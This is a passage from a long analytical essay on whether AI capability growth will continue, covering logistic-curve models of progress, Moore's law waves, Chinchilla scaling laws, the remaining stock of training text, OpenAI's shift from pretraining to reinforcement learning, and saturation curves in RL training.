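| 18 | 4.9-fold a year | 1.1-fold a year | 8 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 3.3-fold a year | 1.01-fold a year | 23 | 2.9 |

Growth nearly ends within 18 months, roughly the time one step takes. The total progress remaining at month 0 is a factor of 2.9, which would have taken only about nine months on the old trend. A long record of past growth doesn't change this, because the earlier methods have already produced nearly all their gains.

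The stop would also be hard to see at first. At month 9 the two gains, 2.8 and 2.3, differ by less than METR's uncertainty about a single model.

### A theorem about a fixed list of methods

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published a formal version of this idea as a challenge to METR's exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat a language model's capability as the product of its component technologies. Their theorem considers k of them, each a logistic curve σ that rises from 0 to 1, with inflection points at equal distances α (at least 2):

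f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for f in three periods:

- Before time 0, f is proportional to e^(kx), give or take a factor of 5.
- From time 0 until the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1, so growth has ended.

The proof uses the fact that a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential long before its inflection point and almost exactly 1 long after it. Multiplying k exponentials gives e^(kx). As time passes each inflection point, a factor close to 1 replaces one of the exponentials in the product.

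Ge and colleagues conclude from the middle period that "progress continues exponentially until the final inflection point", but note that the base of the exponential decays. The decay deserves more weight than the claim of exponential progress, because the growth rate of f, which is the slope of its logarithm, falls by about 1 with every inflection point. An invented case with five methods and inflection points at times 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 shows how large this effect is.

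| Time | Inflection points passed | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

The doubling time quadruples between the first inflection point and the last. On a logarithmic chart, f is steepest at the start and then keeps flattening, with no straight stretch after time 0. This would also happen if the methods were unevenly spaced. The logarithm of a single logistic curve bends downward everywhere, so a sum of such logarithms does too, for any number of methods at any dates. The percentage growth rate of a product of logistic curves therefore never rises.

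METR's doubling time instead gets shorter when the trend line starts later, so the theorem's product can't describe the whole series unless the measured speed-up isn't real.

The problem is that, in the product, methods raise capability before anyone has invented them. A logistic curve that starts from 0 has no lowest value on a logarithmic scale, so each factor multiplies capability by e in every unit of time, however far in the future its inflection point is. Reinforcement learning would already have been driving progress at full speed in 2019. In the sum of S-curves above, by contrast, a method's factor starts at 1, so the method has no effect before it arrives. Ge and colleagues simplified their model to prove the theorem. In the version they fitted to METR's data, which projects a plateau soon after mid-2026, the second factor is 1 plus a multiple of reasoning ability. This factor starts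 at 1, so the product can grow faster when reasoning arrives.

With either kind of factor, a fixed set of methods eventually stops producing gains, so growth can stay steady only if new methods keep arriving. Ge and colleagues also make this point. They read METR's extrapolation as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will continue, which they call plausible given the past decade. They leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge how likely another breakthrough as large as reasoning is. So they disagree with METR mostly about whether a past rate of invention can be extrapolated.

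### If gains add instead

The argument so far assumes that the methods' effects multiply. Ge and colleagues defend this assumption by observing that a strong base model is useful alone and much more useful with reasoning, while reasoning is impossible without one. They also concede that validating the assumption will take substantial further work.

Adding the gains gives a very different result. If capability starts at 1 and each method adds 7 units, the first method multiplies capability by 8.

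| Methods so far | Gains multiply | Gains add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 15 |
| 3 | 512 | 22 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 29 |

In the right-hand column, the fourth method raises capability by less than a third. The curve flattens on a logarithmic chart even though methods arrive as regularly as before and each adds at least as much as the last. Gains that add together can still produce exponential growth, but only if each method contributes about eight times as much as the one before it.

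Whether gains add or multiply also depends on the unit. Ho and colleagues' formula linking the ECI to the time horizon implies that adding about 13 points to the ECI, on its current scale, multiplies the time horizon by 8. The model assumes that later methods add as many ECI points as earlier ones did. That assumption sounds modest, but it sounds much bolder when restated as later methods multiplying the time horizon by as much as earlier ones did.

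### Why would the arrivals be regular?

The worked example assumes that a new method arrives exactly every 18 months, but inventions usually arrive less regularly. If methods arrived at random, still averaging one every 18 months, a three-year period would bring two on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and there would be about a one in seven chance that it brought none. The resulting growth would not look smooth.

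Growth would be much steadier if it came from many small improvements. If each one raised capability by only 10%, fourfold annual growth would take between 14 and 15 improvements a year. Over three years the total would be about 44, give or take 7, so growth would typically be within 15% of its average, measured in logarithms. Frequent small improvements can therefore produce a smooth trend even if they follow no schedule and the large methods matter little.

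Steadily rising compute could also produce a smooth trend. If capability follows a power law in compute, and developers multiply compute by the same factor every year, then capability also grows by a fixed factor every year. Sevilla and Roldán estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the exponent were 0.5, that growth alone would double capability every year. The smoothness would then come from budgets and chip supply, which companies plan years ahead, rather than from the timing of ideas.

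These explanations are alternatives to the sum of S-curves, but they can also be combined with it. Steady growth in compute, or a steady flow of small improvements, would not explain a change in pace. The jump and steeper slope that Epoch AI found for reasoning models look like the effect of one large method, while the straight trends before and after the jump are easier to attribute to compute.

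### One invention that looks like years of progress

Compute may also explain why algorithms seem to improve steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the sources of an efficiency gain estimated earlier by Anson Ho and others, who found that pretraining algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An algorithm is ten times more efficient if it reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute.

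To see whether a constant stream of inventions could explain a gain of that size, Gundlach and colleagues tested the likely candidates on a small language model. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much this changed the compute needed to reach a set level of performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

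The team then compared two complete designs at several sizes: the transformer, which today's large language models use, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that the transformer displaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage increases with scale. The researchers extrapolated from these results and estimated that the gain from the LSTM to early transformers was 352-fold for a typical notable model of 2023.

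They found one other change whose benefit grows with scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected the standard advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. The full reconstruction gives a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. That total is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap might come from better data, many untested small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

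In the sum of S-curves, the transformer has no fixed G. It was introduced once, but its advantage over the LSTM grows as long as developers keep adding compute, and on a chart that growth looks like a steady flow of new ideas. The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is any measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

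The 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation, from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights to training runs of about 10²² arithmetic operations. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change the multipliers considerably, and that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. The evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

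### Better data as a steady source of gains

Training text has also improved, which the experiments on model design left out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one publicly documented model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would help a model.

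Filtering and collecting text can produce many small gains, which fits the idea of a steady flow better than the history of model design does. But the gains were uneven from year to year. The Pile, a deliberately varied collection that included scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse on these benchmarks than the collection from 2019. Patel and Han think its variety helped little with general multiple-choice questions. They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. Drawing on both sets of findings, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from data quality, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes.

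Both experiments also provide a small test of whether separate gains multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested separately, including the switch from the LSTM, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, whereas the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year from better recipes and better data. That comes to about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold. In each case, the logarithm of the combined gain was roughly 70% of the logarithm of the product.

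These are improvements within pretraining, and whole training methods may combine differently. If they fell short by the same proportion, the worked example would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. With a constant shortfall, growth would be slower but still exponential. If the shortfall worsened with each additional method, the growth rate would fall over time.

Neither experiment covers the methods behind the recent speed-up. The reconstruction of algorithmic progress stops at 2023, and Patel and Han note that so many of the past two years' gains came from reinforcement learning that we can't tell from pretraining alone where AI progress is heading. In pretraining, the evidence suggests that progress came more from rising compute, a few large changes and better data than from a long series of small inventions in model design.

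### Six waves of transistors

Computer chips are the best-known example of long exponential growth. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles every one to two years. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, examined whether growth was that steady. They used the densest chip released each year from 1959 to 2013, first by Fairchild Semiconductor and later by Intel.

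They began by reproducing Moore's law. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early period and every 25 months afterwards. Part of this growth came from larger chips rather than miniaturisation, since chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Transistors per square millimetre doubled more slowly, every 17 months at first and every 33 months after the early 1970s.

The number of transistors is density times area, so its growth in doublings per year is the sum of theirs. A doubling every 33 months is 0.36 doublings a year, and a doubling every 8.3 years is 0.12. Together they make 0.48 doublings a year, or one every 25 months, which is the rate Burg and Ausubel found for the number of transistors.

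Density alone turned out to be uneven. A steady exponential with one change of pace fitted poorly, and all the data points after 1999 lay above it. A formula that adds up successive logistic waves did better:

density = sum of Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Each wave i has its own ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection point τ. The best version had six waves, with inflection points in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The formula adds the waves together, and the sum grows exponentially only because each ceiling is roughly ten times the one before.

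The waves account for the smooth trend quite precisely. If density rises tenfold in six years, it doubles every 22 months. If it then stays flat for three years, it has doubled every 33 months on average over the nine years, which matches the straight line through the later data. The long-run trend was real, even though density was usually growing faster than the trend or barely growing.

The gaps between midpoints ranged from 6 to 11 years, and the ceilings rose by factors of 8 to 22 from the first wave to the fifth. The trend therefore looked straight over half a century even though the waves were not strictly regular. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular inventions, including the silicon-gate transistor around 1971 and deep-ultraviolet laser lithography in the 1990s, though they present some of these links as tentative.

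The number of waves is less certain than their existence. Burg and Ausubel scored each curve on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for additional adjustable numbers, so that lower scores were better. The exponential scored −26, a version with only two long waves scored −40 and the six-wave version scored −46. The same history could therefore be read as two methods or six. The six waves were proposed by software that searched specifically for growth followed by several flat years, so it was likely to find that pattern if the data allowed it. The data also follow only one family of products, so some of the pauses may reflect Intel's launch schedule. Burg and Ausubel note that a manufacturer has good economic reasons to keep selling established products for a while before introducing the next generation.

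Marketing researchers had already built the same pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed the model and compared it with Moore's law and other smooth growth curves. The choice of model suggests that a step followed by a pause is common enough in technology, whatever the industry, to be worth forecasting.

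### When the next technology never came

Airspeed records show how such a series can end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay that otherwise warns against predicting plateaus too early, attributes the record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, and then a better one took over. The last generation, which the essay identifies as ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record hasn't risen since. The account is brief and presented as the author's own understanding, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

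The speed record rose for decades even though each engine type had a limit. It stopped rising partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten, there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster.

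## When does more pretraining stop paying?

Pretraining was the first training method that people declared exhausted. In late 2024, press reports claimed that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost, and over the next year leading developers did turn to other methods. Researchers have a formula for how much a larger run should improve a model, which we can use to judge that claim.

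### The scaling law

A pretrained model gives a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run:

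loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because parts of text, such as the name a novelist gives a new character, can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. Advice from 2020 was to use most of a tenfold increase in compute to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as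 DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of benchmarks.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants fit the data badly, mostly because the paper had rounded them and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and obtained:

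loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### What ten times more compute buys

The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to three larger runs that increase parameters and tokens equally.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
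| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor. The first lowers the loss by only 2.7%, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. This improvement applies to every token, so it adds up over a long answer.

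The gains depend on having more text as well as a larger model. Many developers before 2022 trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size. By the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on that much text would have a loss of 1.949, which is higher than the loss of the 221-billion-parameter model in the table. A developer who increased only the model's size would have seen the gains level off, and could easily have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit when the cause was too little text.

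The bottom rows are rough estimates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further a run's compute exceeded that of the runs used to fit it.

### Why benchmark scores jump or flatten

Loss can fall smoothly while benchmark scores follow a very different curve. Suppose a model's chance of a mistake at each step of a problem falls by a third with every tenfold increase in compute. One benchmark has one-step questions, and another has problems that need 20 correct steps in a row.

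| Compute | Mistakes per step | Score, one step | Score, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 94% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 96% | 45% |

The same steady fall in mistakes looks like a plateau on the one-step score and a breakthrough on the 20-step score. The one-step score gains 10 points, then 7, 4, 3 and 2, while the 20-step score gains 1 point, then 5, 10, 14 and 15.

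### How close is the floor?

In the formula, gains keep shrinking as the loss approaches its floor, E, but they never stop abruptly. Nobody can measure E directly, and estimates of it come from extending the fitted curve far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues' correction raised the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82. That change is larger than the gap between the floor and the loss of the 221-billion-parameter model in the table above, so we can't use the formula to tell how close today's models are to the floor. E also depends on the kind of text, since some text is more predictable.

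### How much text is left?

In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*).

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, assuming an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and roughly four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. They then assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training and that developers can use the same text several times, which makes the effective stock up to five times larger. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives 306 trillion tokens.

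How long the stock of text lasts depends on how much developers use per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on much more text because it costs less to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would be enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. If developers used five times as much text as the rule suggests, the stock would run out by 2027. Overall, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

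Even then, developers could train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be worth up to two more tenfold increases in compute before the gains levelled off.

Claims that the text has already run out, taken literally, don't fit the estimates, since the largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the world has reached "peak data", and Elon Musk as saying that AI training has exhausted all human data. It is more plausible that developers had used up most of the *best* text, but forecasts of that kind have failed before. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed their forecast after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material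 than curated collections, and that repeating text did little harm.

### What the next tenfold increase costs

A pretraining run can also be too expensive even while the scaling law still holds. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5. At constant prices, a run with ten times the compute would cost $2 billion, and one with a hundred times would cost $20 billion. Each tenfold increase would remove only a third of the remaining gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss the scaling law allows.

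Chips were scarce too. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have taken 10²⁷ operations and used at least 200,000 of those GPUs for months. OpenAI also needed them to serve its users and run experiments, and Josh You said that tying up so many "would be pretty irresponsible".

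Larger models also cost more to use. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, lists prices per token 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o. It also quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

This limit moves as the industry builds more capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a run ten times larger would take up the same share of new chips about two and a half years later. Developers have also been lengthening their runs, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

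### The case for a stall

Transformer traces the claim that scaling was dead to headlines in autumn 2024, when companies were reportedly gaining too little from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's next two major models seemed to confirm the claim.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as the next step in scaling up pretraining. According to the Substack essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and the model did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. In the essay's view, OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

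GPT-5 followed in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Scaling slowed at other developers too. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some developers did train much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models.

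This is good evidence that more pretraining was no longer the best use of a developer's money. It is much weaker evidence that more pretraining had stopped improving models, because the comparison is between GPT-4.5 and models that had improved in other ways.

### Was GPT-4.5 below the trend?

A fairer test is whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its pretraining compute would predict. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. Because the releases were so close together, differences in the models' performance should mostly reflect compute. The essay estimated how these models' benchmark scores rise with compute and extended the trend line to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that line.

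A tenfold increase is also only half a generation by OpenAI's earlier standard, as the name GPT-4.5 suggests. People should therefore have expected roughly the small improvement that disappointed them.

The test is imperfect because it applies a trend from one company's models to another's and relies on estimated compute figures. A commenter on the essay adds that training after pretraining has become more effective and perhaps more focused on benchmarks, so the effect of pretraining is hard to isolate without access to the base models. Still, the test compares GPT-4.5 directly with a pretraining trend and shows no shortfall.

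### The cheaper option

Reasoning methods gave developers a much cheaper way to improve their models. Until 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (all the training that follows). The RL techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs an additional $400 million, while tripling post-training costs an additional $4 million.

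Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, the total cost drops from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data that varies with the benchmark. The estimate also leaves out the extra experiments that developers needed. But even a saving half as large would explain why a company short of chips and under competitive pressure chose a smaller model for GPT-5.

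An advantage like this is temporary because it depends on post-training using only a small share of training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that developers could not sustain the rapid growth of RL compute for much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Reasoning can also make a larger base model more valuable. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* gives two reasons. First, pretraining improves a model more generally than RL, which improves particular skills and can make others worse. A company whose customers want many different things would need RL for each of those things. Second, long chains of reasoning are expensive to produce, and a larger model may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. At some point, the savings from using fewer tokens outweigh the higher price per token. The essay doesn't work out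 where that point is, so it doesn't show when pretraining could become attractive again.

### Meta's claim and the larger runs of 2026

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), Meta claims that its new pretraining recipe needs less than a tenth as much compute as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach a given level of performance. The company says it spent nine months rebuilding its model design, optimization and data selection. It based the comparison on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models trained with the new recipe.

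This is Meta's own claim, and Fortune (2026) reported it as such. Meta does not say in its post how it measured performance, and a comparison based on small models may not hold at full size. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Patel and Han measured a gain of only 1.57-fold a year from better public recipes and data, so Meta may partly have been catching up with its competitors. If the claim is right, though, Meta got the equivalent of a tenfold larger run without using the extra compute, which would mean its earlier recipe was well short of what pretraining can do.

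Some evidence also suggests that developers have returned to larger pretraining runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* covers the April 2026 release, though the description in the title is the outlet's, not a quotation from OpenAI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Mythos used about 10²⁷ operations and that larger or better pretraining explained much of its improvement. He based the figure on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and the company has not confirmed it.

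In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many. If so, Epoch AI was right that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. But these are OpenAI's own statements, and they don't include the share of compute that went to pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

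### A ceiling, a high price or a better alternative?

The evidence best fits the explanation that post-training became, for a time, a cheaper way to improve models than pretraining. If pretraining had hit a ceiling, GPT-4.5 should have fallen short of the trend, and the one direct comparison suggests it didn't. A chip shortage also mattered, because it made a 10²⁷-operation run impractical for OpenAI in 2025. But the shortage alone doesn't explain why OpenAI used a smaller run for GPT-5 than one it had already completed, whereas the much better return on post-training does.

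That conclusion is reasonably firm only up to the scale of GPT-4.5, about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations by the essay's estimates. To judge whether it holds for larger runs, outsiders would need to know how much compute went to pretraining and how good the base model was before RL. OpenAI has published neither for Astra.

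## When does reinforcement learning level off?

Reinforcement learning (RL) had become the cheaper way to improve models by 2025, but if a developer keeps training one model on one set of problems, the model's success rate approaches a ceiling, often well below 100%. Researchers have measured such ceilings and then raised them by changing the training procedure or the model, so a run that levels off is weak evidence that RL can't produce further gains.

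### The saturating curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an RL counterpart to the scaling law for pretraining. They describe a run with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed (the pass rate) on problems similar to the training problems but kept out of training. C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

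As an illustration, suppose a model starts at 0.25, its ceiling is 0.61 and it reaches the midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With B at 1, increasing training from 5,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds 11 percentage points, and increasing it further to 100,000 adds only about 5 more. A larger B brings the model to the same ceiling sooner.

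This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. It therefore doesn't show when performance will level off, and a developer who increases compute faster will reach the flat part sooner.

Reinforcement learning (RL) approaches its ceiling much more abruptly than pretraining does. Close to the ceiling, ten times more compute divides the remaining gap by 10^B. In most of Khatri and colleagues' larger runs, B was between 1.6 and 2.5. At 1.7, a tenfold increase in compute removes 98% of the gap, compared with about a third in pretraining. The comparison is rough because the RL gap is measured in pass rate and the pretraining gap in loss, but it helps explain why a single RL run can seem to stop improving while pretraining gains fade slowly.

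### Predicting the end of a run

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 math problems. At each step, the model typically made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and a program checked the final answers. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection.

For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the start because early progress is fast and irregular. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later results closely followed the curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. When they started the fits at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

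This test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. The published constants for the run (a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and B of 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a stretch where the curve was already nearly flat. The same is true of the standard runs, which the team fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000. Their published constants imply that about 90% of the gain came before the forecast began. The results are good evidence that researchers can tell where a run will end once it has begun to flatten, but much weaker evidence that they could have predicted the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

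### What raises the ceiling

Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest improvements. Precision matters because, in this kind of training, some chips generate the model's attempts while others update its weights. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training algorithm relies on the ratio between those probabilities. The loss function (here, the formula that turns successes and failures into changes to the weights) also made a large difference.

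Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied its settings.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.61 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per step, up from 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.71 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

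Other choices mainly affect how fast the model approaches its ceiling. For example, the chips that generate attempts can wait for each round of training to finish, or they can receive new weights as soon as these are ready. The second arrangement leaves fewer chips idle, so the model reaches almost the same ceiling sooner. The method of scaling rewards made little difference to either the speed or the ceiling.

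These two kinds of choice are not clearly separate. When the team reversed one choice at a time in the full recipe, every version ended up within 0.02 of the others, even the versions without the precision fix or the new loss function. The precision fix helps most with loss functions that are sensitive to numerical errors, and ScaleRL already used a less sensitive one. Improvements to an RL recipe can therefore overlap, as improvements to pretraining did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

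A recipe with a higher ceiling can also look worse at first. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.25, the published constants give 0.53 for standard batches and 0.33 for large batches after 5,000 GPU-hours. After 100,000 GPU-hours, large batches are ahead, at 0.64 to 0.61. A developer who chose after a short trial would pick standard batches, which have the lower ceiling, and might later mistake their plateau for a limit of RL.

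The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so the ceiling it gives applies to one training recipe, not to RL in general. Across these experiments, changes in procedure alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.645, with the same model size and the same problems.

### Why the same problems stop helping

The way RL algorithms assign credit suggests one reason for the flattening. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

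advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success has a reward of 1, the successes have an advantage of 1.73 and the failures have an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

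When a model solves a problem half the time, a group of attempts at it almost always includes both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups contain a success, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore contribute least to training.

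Problems also stop contributing when they become too easy. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%. As training continues on a fixed set, more problems become too easy, while the model still can't solve many of the hardest. This would make the curve flatten below 100% even if the algorithm made perfect use of the remaining signal.

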